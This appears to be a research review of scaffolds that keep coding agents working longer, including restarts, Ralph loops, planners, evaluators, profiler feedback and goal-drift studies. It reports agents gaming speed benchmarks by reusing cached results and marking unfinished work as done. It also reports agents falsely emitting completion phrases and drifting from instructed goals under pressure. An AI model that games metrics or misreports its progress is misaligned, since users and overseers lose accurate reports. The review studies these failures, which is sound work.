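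The results do show that keeping an agent busy can help very little. On one task, eight runs that began identically ended with best scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and most of the weaker runs went for long periods without improving. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge how similar the submitted programs were in approach, and found that each run mostly kept refining one kind of program, even though Copilot regularly compacted the conversation.

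Cai and colleagues then tested restarts and parallel attempts separately on 11 of the tasks, with equal spending on model tokens. They rescaled the scores for each task so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1.

- Uninterrupted runs averaged 0.45.
- Runs in which the scaffold cleared the conversation at set points and kept the files averaged 0.55.
- Runs in which the scaffold split the agent into four branches, kept their conversations and continued with the best one averaged 0.57.
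- Runs that combined the two methods averaged 0.71.

Clearing the conversation alone raised the average score on six tasks and lowered it on five. The losses were all below 6 per cent, while two of the gains were 30 and 66 per cent. A single restart on a real project may therefore lower the score, but any loss will probably be small and the gain could be large. Running several restarts and keeping the best result reduces the risk, if the score can be trusted.

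Across all 13 tasks, the combined method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs that shared the same budget. On the simulated processor, the average score rose from 120 to 135. The exception was a codebreaking task with 200 puzzles, where uninterrupted runs solved 155 on average and the combined method solved 145.

The wording of the restart message made no measurable difference. In each round, the scaffold told two of the four fresh agents to choose a different approach and not to spend the session tuning the existing one. These two agents produced the winning branch in 81 of 178 rounds (46 per cent), compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. However, all four agents started without the old conversation, so the instruction might help an agent that still has it.

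In early trials, Cai and colleagues had the scaffold restart the agent only when progress stalled, and 15 of 25 such runs used up their budgets without a restart. Small improvements counted as progress, so an agent that was only making tweaks never triggered one. They then switched to restarting after one third and two thirds of the budget.

### What a new agent needs to inherit

*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) varied what each new agent received. The agents were asked to write a program that plans how to copy data between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible. They used o3, an older OpenAI model, with up to 100 evaluations per run. The table gives the average cost of the best plan. The best published human solution costs $626.

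| Set-up | Average cost |
|---|---|
| One agent, one conversation | $903 |
| One agent, with summaries of older conversation | $766 |
| New agents that inherit only the best code | $700 |
| New agents that inherit code, logs and results | $682 |
| New agents that inherit written findings | $667 |
| New agents that inherit all of these | $665 |

New agents that received only the best code achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement. Adding the written findings helped more than adding the raw logs. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of restarting, because the single agent stopped running useful experiments before it had used its 100 evaluations, although a user would face that problem too.

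Written findings can also keep a new agent from abandoning a good idea too soon. In one run, the plan cost $772 when an agent began rewriting the program to use a formal optimisation method. The cost rose to $1,104, and the next attempt failed to reduce it. A later agent kept the method, simplified the problem and reduced the cost to $644. An agent that saw only the scores might well have gone back to the old program.

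Karimi and colleagues also tried a prompt that advised the agents to treat the task as an optimisation problem and then approximate the solution. This advice reduced the average cost from $798 to $665 with o3, but with the stronger GPT-5.2 the cost was about $622 with or without it. Adding the full mathematical formulation to the advice brought no measurable benefit.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026), a less formal report, describes a scaffold that kept a coding assistant running for tens of hours by replying "Please don't stop" each time it ended its turn. After a few hours the assistant became less active and often fell into idle loops, even with ordinary compaction. Restarting also helped here, with the session reset every hour. But the assistant was free to choose what to do, so there was no metric to show whether the extra activity was useful.

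### Targets on existing code

In *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers*, Ju (2026) had Claude Code work on a real repository for finding neighbouring points in particle detector data. One search took about 360 milliseconds, and Ju told the agent not to stop until it took less than 200. He chose that target because it might be unreachable, hoping the agent would keep forming hypotheses after the first comfortable gain.

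The final version took 268 milliseconds, about a quarter less than at the start. Claude's fastest version took 260, but a later audit by Codex found a small error in its results that the original tests had missed. Ju warns that the runs cannot show how much the persistent goal contributed. They also cannot show whether the 200-millisecond target made the error more likely, because no run had an easier target.

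People who use agents to speed up code for graphics processors also intervene in this way. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes people stepping in only when progress stalls, usually to direct the agents towards more aggressive strategies or to supply a reference the agents failed to find. This gives an agent more to work with than an order to continue, but the paper describes the practice without testing it.

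More rounds of revision do not necessarily bring more optimisation, either. *KernelBenchX* (2026) tested repeated revision of programs for graphics processors and found that the share of correct programs rose from 18.2 to 30.7 per cent, while the average speedup fell from 1.58 to 1.44 times. The average fell partly because the newly repaired programs were slower than those that had worked from the start. But of 352 revisions checked, most made small repairs or no substantial change to the code, and few were attempts to make it faster. Telling such an agent to continue would probably bring more repairs.

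*TraceML* (2026) compared how Codex and skilled human developers write machine-learning programs, then used a prompt to bring Codex's habits closer to theirs. Codex had almost never made small early edits, but with the prompt it made them more often than the best developers did. The prompt had no effect when it asked for more of something Codex already did at least as often as the developers. When it banned a crude way of testing models, Codex stopped using it, although the best developers still used it about a quarter of the time. Instructions worked best when they named a level the agent had not yet reached, as Fulcrum's prompt about achievable scores also did.

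### Asking about shortcuts

On pass/fail tasks, a general instruction to keep working can be wasteful. *Done, But Still Working* estimated that, with hindsight, stopping when the agent's own tests passed could have saved from under 1 per cent to 57 per cent of the cost, depending on the model and scaffold. But agents also accept results that aren't good enough on these tasks, and asking them a more specific question can help.

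*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) studies cases in which an agent considers a design that meets a requirement, then chooses one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. In one task, the agent had to add a method that repairs failed fields in a record while preserving the others. It first planned to change only the failed fields, then chose a design that could overwrite good ones, which it described as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The resulting code failed 2 of 69 tests.

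One method interrupts the agent just before it writes code. The scaffold sends a message, supposedly from the project's maintainers, saying that they may revise the task description and asking where the agent has decided to depart from it and why. The scaffold then tells the agent that the description will stay as it is and has it recheck each of those decisions. On 113 long programming tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate from 44.3 to 50.2 per cent and increased its cost by about 39 per cent. Three existing methods of self-review raised the success rate by at most 2 points, and one of them roughly tripled the cost.

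The story about revising the description seems to matter, because the success rate fell back to that of the unmodified agent when Wang and Zhang left it out and asked the agent directly about its departures. That figure comes from a single run, and results varied by about 3 points from run to run. It also seems to conflict with Greenblatt's experience that agents readily admit to unfinished work when asked, though Greenblatt asked about work that was plainly missing after the agent had reported back. Wang and Zhang asked about design choices that the agent still considered acceptable.

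## Comparisons of whole scaffolds

Fulcrum changed one part of a scaffold at a time to see what kept its agents working. People who leave agents running overnight use whole scaffolds, which combine restarts, plans, tests and messages that prompt the agent to continue. Several groups have compared these scaffolds, and some newer designs try to improve on a very simple one, the Ralph loop.

### The Ralph loop

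The Ralph loop starts an agent on a project, waits until it stops, and then starts a new one on the same files with the same prompt. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, devised it in 2025 and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* gives its purest form as one line of shell script: `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. This sends the text of PROMPT.md to Claude Code repeatedly until somebody interrupts it. A new session starts whether the last one ended because the agent finished, gave up or asked a question.

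Huntley used the loop to build a programming language called CURSED. His prompts changed over time, but a session went roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the specifications and a plan file, which lists the missing features in order of priority.
2. It chooses the one item it considers most important.
3. It searches the code to make sure that no earlier session has already built it.
4. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part.
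5. It updates the plan file and saves its changes to the project's history.
6. The session ends, and the loop starts the next one with an empty conversation.

Huntley limits each session to one item because he finds that an agent's work gets worse as its context window fills up. Every session must reread the specifications, which he admits is wasteful, but most of the window is still free afterwards. The agent can also pass heavy reading to subagents. One of his prompts allows up to 500 of them, but only one subagent at a time may build and test the program.

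The loop also needs something that rejects bad code, which Huntley calls back pressure. Tests, a type checker or a security scanner can do this, but they have to be fast because they run in every session. He chose Rust for his compiler because its strict checks catch many errors, and accepted slower progress.

With this design an early stop no longer ends the project, but the agents still do less than they are told to. Claude tended to write placeholders instead of working features, and early on it sometimes ignored a capitalized instruction not to. Huntley then ran extra sessions that searched for placeholders and added them to the plan. Some agents missed existing code and duplicated it. On some mornings the program no longer compiled, and Huntley had to choose between discarding the work and writing new prompts to rescue it. He took a month to notice that his specification gave one keyword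 two conflicting definitions. He also threw away the plan file several times and had an agent write a new one by comparing the code with the specifications.

So a person supplied much of the judgement. In *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley still advises people to watch the loop and fix each kind of failure so it can't happen again.

*A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) describes how the method spread. Dex, who runs the software company HumanLayer, first saw it at a meetup in June 2025. Huntley published his post that July and launched CURSED in September, after the loop had built the language in C, then Rust, then Zig. At the meetup, Huntley had also warned of "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long starts adding strange things, such as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Nothing in the loop ends it, so it normally stops too late unless a person steps in.

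Dex's own results varied with how well he had specified the work. He spent an hour, half of it with an engineer, writing standards for some messy web code, then told a loop to make the code match them. After six hours the agent claimed to be finished, and his colleagues' feedback was mostly positive. But the change soon conflicted with their other work, so they never merged it. He now runs such a loop every night and merges one small change each morning. Another time he had one loop write the specifications for a productivity app and a second loop build it, without reading either result. The app was poor, and when he later read the specifications, they were far from what he wanted.

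Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code in December 2025. VentureBeat's *How Ralph Wiggum went from 'The Simpsons' to the biggest name* explains that the user gives the agent a task and a "completion promise", a set phrase to output when the work is done. If the agent tries to stop without outputting the phrase, a stop hook blocks the exit and sends the same prompt again. The plugin's documentation recommends capping the number of rounds, at 20 or 50 for example, in case the task is impossible.

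Dex objects that the plugin misses the point of the method, which is to divide the work into small pieces, each with its own context window. The plugin keeps the agent in one session. Fulcrum's results support his objection, since starting new sessions worked better there than telling the agent to continue in the same conversation. The promise also has the same weakness as Greenblatt's stop hook, because an agent can output the phrase when it isn't true.

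### Five scaffolds on eight long tasks

In 2026, Intelligent Internet, an AI company, compared a Ralph loop with four other scaffolds, including its own product, Zenith. The company's version of Ralph has no plan file. Each new session receives the original requirement and has to find what is still missing from the project and add it. The company built the next three scaffolds by adding to this one.

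| Scaffold | What it adds | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single session | Nothing: one agent decides when it has finished | The agent stops with requirements unmet |
| Ralph | New sessions that search for gaps | Each session searches from scratch, and only a preset cap ends the loop |
| Plan-Ralph | A list of features, written before the work starts | The list goes out of date, and the workers mark their own items as done |
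| Milestone-Ralph | Detailed planning at the start of each milestone, and an independent tester | The roles hardly change, so the loop can stall when the project needs something other than another feature |
| Zenith | An orchestrator that can change the plan, the workers, the testers and the strategy | A model still has to judge when more work is worth its cost |

The orchestrator in Zenith is a language model that supervises the others. After each stage, it decides whether to continue, change the plan, add a worker or a tester, start over with a new strategy, or stop. It can also save a successful method as a skill for later workers. A milestone is complete only after the code passes its automatic checks and reviews and a second tester then uses the program as a customer would.

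The company illustrates this with a browser version of the game Angry Birds. The game may compile and pass its tests even though the slingshot skips frames and the blocks are in the wrong places. A single session may stop at that point. A later Ralph session may notice these faults and try to fix them. Zenith's orchestrator can add a tester that opens the game in a browser and compares screenshots with the specification. If levels keep failing, the orchestrator can add a checklist that every later worker must use.

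The eight tasks were that game, a desktop app, a software library, a chess engine, a forecasting program, the reproduction of two research papers, and a rewrite of the version-control program Git in the language Zig. Intelligent Internet ran the scaffolds with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 at their highest effort settings.

Zenith won five tasks, Ralph won three, and the single session won none. Zenith had the best average rank and cost less than half as much per task as Ralph. Ralph beat the single session on every task the company measured. This is the most useful result here for anyone whose agent stops too early, because the Ralph loop is free and takes one line to write.

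Intelligent Internet was testing a product it plans to release, and it wrote two of the eight tasks itself. It reports ranks because the tasks use different scales, but ranks don't show how much better the winner was. The scaffold with the best single run wins each task, so one lucky run could decide the result. The cost comparison depends partly on the cap the company chose for Ralph, which has no rule for stopping. A lower cap would have made Ralph cheaper and possibly worse.

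On the Git task, Ralph's score rose from 0.16 after the first session to 0.27 after the 36th. A user who had accepted the first stop would have missed this gain of about 70 per cent. The score went through flat stretches, setbacks and sudden jumps, so a rule that ended the loop after a few sessions without progress might have missed much of that gain. But the average gain was only about 0.003 per session, and at some point many users would have preferred not to pay for more.

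Plan-Ralph did worse than plain Ralph on every task from outside Intelligent Internet. The company blames assumptions that the planner made before work on the project began, and workers that marked unfinished items as done. Both explanations are plausible, and Greenblatt's agents also marked unfinished items as done. But Plan-Ralph was the cheapest scaffold apart from the single session, so it may have done worse partly because it did less work. Huntley's loop also has a plan, but the agents update it in every session and he discards it when it goes wrong, so Plan-Ralph's results are evidence against plans that nobody revises rather than against all plans.

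Milestone-Ralph recovered most of the loss. Intelligent Internet credits the independent tester more than the improved planning, but it introduced both in the same scaffold, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

### Anthropic's planner and evaluator

Plan-Ralph takes its idea from a scaffold that Anthropic described in a November 2025 engineering post. A first agent broke a detailed product description into a list of features. A coding agent then implemented one feature at a time and left files recording its progress for the next session. Anthropic says that this scaffold performed well above its baseline before reaching a ceiling. The Intelligent Internet results are consistent with that gain, since Plan-Ralph had a better average rank than the single session.

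Agents in the Anthropic scaffold still went off course on complex tasks, and their finished applications often looked impressive but showed real bugs when somebody used them. Agents that reviewed their own work praised it confidently even when it was mediocre.

In a 2026 post, an Anthropic engineer describes a new version with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator builds the application one feature at a time. An evaluator opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it like a user and checks what it has stored in its database. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what "done" will mean. One stage, a level editor, had 27 criteria. If the work falls below a fixed threshold on product depth, functionality, visual design or code quality, the stage fails and the generator gets detailed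 feedback on the faults.

The engineer gave this scaffold and a single agent, both running on Opus 4.5, the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked about right at first, but the games it made did not work. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, and nothing in the interface showed why. The agent had not properly connected the characters to the part of the program that runs the game.

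The full scaffold planned 16 features in ten stages and produced a game the engineer could play, though it had faults, including a character that sank into a platform and a wall too high to jump over. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. The comparison shows that an agent can stop while the main feature of its program still doesn't work. However, it covers only one request, with one run of each scaffold, and the person who built the scaffold judged the results. It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the evaluator, since the planner had asked for a much larger program. Nobody tried spending the same money on 20 single agents or on a Ralph loop.

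The evaluator took a lot of work to set up. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work, much like the reviewers Greenblatt used. The engineer went through several rounds of reading its logs, finding judgements he or she disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions. Making a separate evaluator sceptical was still far easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

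The scaffold was bulky, slow and expensive, so the engineer tried to simplify it. A drastic cut failed to match the original results and made it hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which was another reason to simplify. The new model could build for more than two hours without the stages, so they were unnecessary. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started building at once and produced a program with fewer features. This looks like an early stop, but the cause is that the agent set out to build less at the start of the run.

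The evaluator now reviewed only the finished build. The simplified scaffold took about four hours and $124 to build a music production program that runs in a browser. In its first review, the evaluator reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that several instruments had no controls, although the specification called for both. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The engineer concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model can't yet do reliably alone.

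An earlier web design experiment by the same engineer shows how hard it is to know when to end such a loop. The evaluator's scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one, so a scaffold that always delivered the last version would sometimes have delivered a worse one. On a site for an art museum, the agent produced a polished but rather ordinary page by the ninth round, then discarded it in the tenth for a virtual gallery with rooms to walk through. A scaffold that stopped when the design seemed settled would have missed the gallery.

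### Returning measurements to the agent

When the task has a number to improve, software can take over part of the evaluator's job. In *PerfAgent*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold for making existing programs faster. They tested it on 202 tasks from Python projects such as NumPy and pandas. In each task, the agent receives the code and a script that runs slowly, and has to make the script run faster without changing what the program does. The agent succeeds if its result is correct and achieves at least 95 per cent of a human expert's speedup.

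Deng and colleagues found that agents often stop after a first modest gain. PerfAgent therefore intercepts the command with which the agent ends its run. The scaffold then does the following:

1. It applies the agent's change and rebuilds the program.
2. It runs the tests that the change could affect. If the build or a test fails, the agent gets the error output and has to try again.
3. Otherwise, it runs the program under a profiler for ten seconds, recording 100 times a second which function is running.
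4. A separate model call condenses the recording into a short summary of where the time goes.
5. The agent receives the summary with the measured speedup and continues from there.

The agent may submit up to five times, and the scaffold keeps the fastest correct version, whichever round it came from.

For example, in one run on NumPy's function for replacing text, the agent's first two versions were 1.40 and 2.36 times as fast as the original. The profiler showed that most of the time still went on creating a separate object for each piece of text, which no change to the Python code could avoid. The agent then wrote a new routine in C that was 5.56 times as fast as the original. In the fourth round it removed another slow step and reached 5.87 times, but the fifth version was slightly slower. On the same task, an agent in OpenHands, a widely used scaffold, stopped after its first quick improvement.

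The table shows the percentage of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert, after Deng and colleagues removed results that gamed the score. The tasks come from two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite.

| Scaffold | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6 | 26 |
| Codex | 17.7 | 39 |
| Loop with timings only | 29.4 | 46 |
| Loop with timings and tests | 20.6 | 46 |
| Loop with timings and profiler | 34.4 | 57 |
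| PerfAgent, with all three | 39.2 | 74 |

Deng and colleagues say that asking the agent to keep going is not enough, because without a concrete target it tends to make one more marginal change and stop again. They add that if nothing checks each new attempt, a version that is faster but wrong looks like progress. They did not test asking alone, because even their weakest loop gave the agent its program's speed. One-sentence nudges did work in the AutoEvolver project, but the agent there could already score its own attempts.

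The comparison between the loops is more informative, because they share the same model and limit of five submissions. Adding the profiler to the timings raised the score on GSO by 5 points. Adding the tests without the profiler lowered it by almost 9, although more of the programs were correct. The agent may have spent its effort on keeping the tests passing and avoided ambitious changes. The tests did help when the agent also had the profiler. The comparison with OpenHands is less direct, because PerfAgent runs on a different basic scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

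Instructing the agent to profile worked poorly compared with having the scaffold take the measurements itself. When Deng and colleagues explained in the prompt how to use the profiler and let the agent decide when to use it, the agent matched the expert on 16.7 per cent of the GSO tasks, slightly below OpenHands, and on 44 per cent of the other tasks.

Agents achieved larger speedups with more rounds, until their budget ran out. On GSO, the average speedup on the script given to the agent rose from 2.5 times after the first submission to 6.4 times after the fifth. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, it rose only from 1.70 to 2.67 times, and nearly all of that gain came in the first three rounds. The later rounds look unproductive partly because few agents reached them. Each task had a budget of $5, and agents spent much of it reading code before they changed anything. Of 100 agents, 89 made a first submission,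 40 made a third and 6 made a fifth.

Deng and colleagues tested this by doubling the $5 budget. With more money, 67 agents submitted a third version and 12 a fifth, and the final average speedup was 4.02. But the first submissions already averaged 2.73, more than the $5 agents had achieved after all five rounds. Much of the benefit of the larger budget therefore came before the agent first tried to stop, and the share of tasks on which it matched the expert rose only from 74 to 77 per cent. A scaffold that requires many rounds on a tight budget can leave too little money for each round.

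An agent that is given measurements can also game them. In an early version of the loop that returned only timings, 18 of the apparent successes on SWE-fficiency-Lite were not real improvements. The script timed many identical runs, so in most of these cases the agent saved the result of the first run and reused it. When Deng and colleagues timed only the first run, the number of such cases fell to 3. The agents had closely followed the metric they were given, so the measurement itself had to be fixed.

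The weaker open model Kimi K2 benefited less. PerfAgent raised its success rate from 3.9 to 5.9 per cent on GSO and from 22 to 32 per cent on the other benchmark. Kimi K2 had trouble finding the relevant information in the profiler's output and making the corresponding changes, and more rounds do not fix these problems.

### How much the feedback has to contain

*PerfAgent* does not show how an agent would do with a message that only sends it back to work. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, although its tasks are pass/fail. Agents built a small web server and then received up to 100 change requests, one after another. Each request contained five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record, and was followed by new hidden tests. The written instructions contained everything the agent needed to pass. The score is the number of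 rounds an agent completes before it fails.

Without a second attempt, GLM-5, the best of the seven open models, lasted an average of 6.2 rounds in its best scaffold. Agents often got small rules wrong, such as by accepting an empty value in a required field. These errors left work unfinished that the agent considered done, much like the false finishes in the recorded runs.

Sobal and colleagues then allowed two retries after a failure and varied the feedback the agent received. In the scaffold OpenCode, GLM-5 completed 4.5 rounds without retries, 10.7 with retries and only a notice that tests had failed, and 57.0 with retries and detailed error messages. Qwen3.5-122B completed 2.8 rounds with only the notice and 39.4 with the detailed messages. Learning that the work was unfinished helped GLM-5 somewhat, but most of the improvement came from learning what was wrong. This supports the view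 of Deng and colleagues, although an agent asked to speed up a program could at least time it.

Retries helped the stronger models up to about the fifth attempt and very little after that, so capping attempts at around five would barely hurt their results on this kind of task. But the error messages came from the same tests that decided the score. Users rarely have complete tests for changes they have just thought of, and an agent that gets its feedback from incomplete tests would stop once it had done what those tests cover.

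The choice of scaffold mattered even when the feedback was the same. GLM-5 completed 57.0 rounds in OpenCode and 15.1 in mini-SWE-agent. Models did not reliably do better in their own developer's scaffold, and both Qwen models did significantly worse in Qwen's scaffold than in OpenCode.

Some of these differences have nothing to do with how persistent or capable the model is. OpenHands raises an error if the agent sends the same message four times in a row. This is a sensible guard against endless loops, but the error stayed in the session and made every later request fail, which ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 projects. In other runs, agents trying to restart their server used too broad a command and shut down their own scaffold. OpenCode ended some runs because the model tried to use a tool while the scaffold was compacting the conversation. A user who saw only that the work had stopped halfway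 could easily mistake any of these failures for the agent stopping early, but prompting the agent to persist would not have prevented them.

### Which parts are worth paying for

The best-supported method is to return specific results to the agent when it tries to stop. Two independent groups varied the content of this feedback and found large differences. The method is also fairly cheap. PerfAgent cost $2.88 per task on GSO and $4.25 on SWE-fficiency-Lite, about 1.3 and 2.1 times the average cost of one OpenHands run. It also beat the best of five OpenHands runs at less than half their total cost, even though Deng and colleagues chose the best run with the help of the hidden tests. But someone has to write the tests and make the measurement hard to game. Long projects are expensive in any case. Sobal and colleagues estimate that running their 20 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cost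 about $13,600, or $680 each.

Starting new sessions that look for what is missing also has good support, since Ralph beat the single session throughout the Intelligent Internet study and restarts worked in Fulcrum's experiments. This approach spends up to whatever cap the user sets. None of the scaffolds here has a proven rule for when another session is no longer worth its cost, and measuring progress by budget used encourages the waste that Fulcrum saw. A user can at least keep the best version so far, as PerfAgent does, so that stopping late wastes money but doesn't make the result worse.

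The case for an independent evaluator is weaker but still reasonable. It rests on Milestone-Ralph, which also changed the planning, and on one engineer's experience with a scaffold that cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. An evaluator makes the most sense for faults that ordinary tests miss, such as a game that doesn't respond to its controls. A plan helps if it gets the agent to attempt more than it otherwise would, but it can do harm if nobody is allowed to revise it.

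The only study that supports the adaptive orchestrator as a whole comes from its own developer. The orchestrator cost less than Ralph, which is promising, but someone starting out could first try a Ralph loop with a cap, good tests and a script that reports the metric after every session. That would show how much is left for an orchestrator to improve.

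## Tests of whether agents keep to the metric they were given

Researchers have tested metric neglect much less directly than early stopping. Few experiments give a coding agent a ranked list of aims and measure how it divides its effort over a long run. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it covers only aims related to safety, such as security and privacy. Saebo and colleagues say it is unknown whether the results extend to choices such as readability against performance. The other evidence comes from experiments with stock-trading agents, short tests of single instructions, and benchmarks that show what agents changed in the code.

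A complaint about lost priorities can also mean several things. Suppose a user tells an agent to make a program faster and keep its code clean. The agent might do any of the following:

- work on something else, such as documentation
- start with speed but give it less priority as the run gets longer
- work on speed throughout but make only trivial changes
- make the program faster and let the code become messy

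As with Greenblatt's research agents, a reminder of the metric would do little to help an agent that is already trying to improve speed but choosing poor changes.

### Competing goals in a trading game

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. Their agent managed a simulated investment fund. They instructed it in the system prompt either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of these goals. During the run, they gave the agent news articles and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the other goal, none of which included an instruction to switch.

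The drift score is the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. When the prompt only stated the profit goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt described profit as the agent's "one and only goal" and included an instruction to ignore emissions completely.

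In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. A coding agent is in a similar position when it has to repair a test suite before it can start optimising. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the original goal after 16 steps of pursuing the temporary one, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to the original goal after 64. Agents were more likely to leave old investments unsold than to make new ones that conflicted with the goal.

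To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instruction could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

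Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading game with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

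A coding agent that takes over a long transcript may pick up its predecessor's distractions in the same way. This is a reason to restart with a fresh context and a short note, though Cerebras found that stray results left in a project's files could also mislead later sessions. When Menon and colleagues tried a second simulation, in which agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, they found that inherited drift depended heavily on the setting, so the size of the effect in a codebase is hard to predict.

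They also tested what happens when the goal changes during a run, by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps to ask for lower emissions instead of profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the version with extended reasoning usually switched to the new one. A user who changes an agent's system prompt during a run should therefore check that the agent is pursuing the new goal.

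### Efficiency against security in a codebase

Saebo and colleagues tested the question with coding agents, which worked in the scaffold OpenCode and completed 12 programming tasks in one codebase. In a file of standing instructions, which OpenCode inserts into the system prompt, the researchers told the agent which of two values to favour. In some runs, the code had comments with arguments for the other value. Three models, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, did ten runs in each condition.

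In one conflict, over running time, the instruction was to make a payment service fast by reusing a stored login check, while the comments favoured checking again before each sensitive operation. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. A judge model that looked for deliberate violations found the same rise from 0 to 100 per cent. The other two models rarely broke the instruction, apart from one Grok run that did so on every task. When the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed, there was no comparable drift.

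This shows that a coding agent can abandon an efficiency goal without forgetting it. The order of the tasks was random, so the rise does not come from harder tasks at the end. But the agent had also read more warnings by then, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a longer run from the effect of accumulated pressure. Some owners would also want an agent to take a security warning seriously. The experiment did not test whether agents drift into work that lacks this justification, such as documentation.

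Without any opposing comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke a rule about putting test passwords directly in the code more and more often. The judge model did not find that they had planned to break it. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule, which would be closer to forgetting than to deciding to break it.

### Instructions that lose force

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents had a standing instruction to follow as they wrote a series of functions. The odds that an agent complied fell by about 5.6 per cent on average with each additional function. If that rate were constant, an agent that started at 90 per cent compliance would be at about 84 per cent ten functions later. The actual decline was uneven, and the pattern emerged only during the analysis, so a planned test is still needed. Some agents also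 broke the instruction early and followed it again later, which doesn't look like steady forgetting.

A long session can change an agent's tone without making it lose the task, so a change of tone is poor evidence that the agent has lost sight of its metric. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real coding sessions, copied them at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models had become noticeably less like the usual reserved assistant. The change often appeared at the earliest point measured, and compaction did not reliably undo it. But when agents continued the same task, the long history made their tool calls more accurate.

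One short exchange reminding the model how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. Results from control messages suggested that part of this effect came from the interruption itself.

The content of the reminder mattered much more in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). A model had to keep a running count while the scaffold inserted irrelevant text before every message, and the count was wrong in 37 per cent of lines. When the scaffold also supplied the exact count at every step, there were no errors. Extra text of the same length without the count left 43 per cent of lines wrong. The exact count gave the model the answer, so it is stronger help than "speed comes first", which only states a priority. A fresh measurement of the program's running time would be more like supplying the count.

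Some scaffolds now send reminders only when an agent seems likely to need one. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a scaffold whose builders found that rules in the system prompt lost influence as the conversation grew. OpenDev repeats a rule just before the decision it concerns. It also sends a message about unfinished items, like the one Anthropic suggests for Opus 5.5, but after a limited number of these messages it lets the agent stop.

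In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model keeps a record of the task and decides when to show part of it to the working agent again. This improved success on two benchmarks with several models as the working agent. The result suggests that well-timed reminders help, but the benchmarks only measure whether agents complete tasks. Greenblatt had to remind his agents to put one legitimate aim ahead of another, which these benchmarks don't test.

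### Small changes to the right number

Code optimisation benchmarks give the agent one clear metric, so they show what it does when it has little else to work on. *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 498 tasks like those in the PerfAgent experiments. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, was clearly working on the right metric. It made the code faster and passed the project's tests on 90 per cent of the tasks, and only 1 per cent of its changes passed the tests but slowed the code down.

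It beat the human expert's speedup on 43 per cent of tasks, yet its overall score was only 0.225, where 1 means matching the expert. The score is a harmonic mean, which weights low results heavily. If an agent achieves 1.2 times the expert's speedup on one task and 0.1 times on another, the ordinary average is 0.65 but the harmonic mean is about 0.18. A low overall score therefore doesn't mean that the typical change was trivial, though many changes fell well short of the expert's speedup.

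Ma and colleagues traced the shortfall to where the agents edited the code. More than 68 per cent of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited, even though agents and experts usually changed the same files. Agents tended to store results for reuse or add a shortcut for a special case, while experts reduced the work the program did for each item. On one pandas task, the expert avoided a slow data conversion and made the code 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data with no missing values and made the code 2.3 times as fast.

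When agents fell short of the expert, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions out of a permitted 100. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents settle for the first measurable gain. The action counts fit that explanation, but they would also fit agents running out of ideas.

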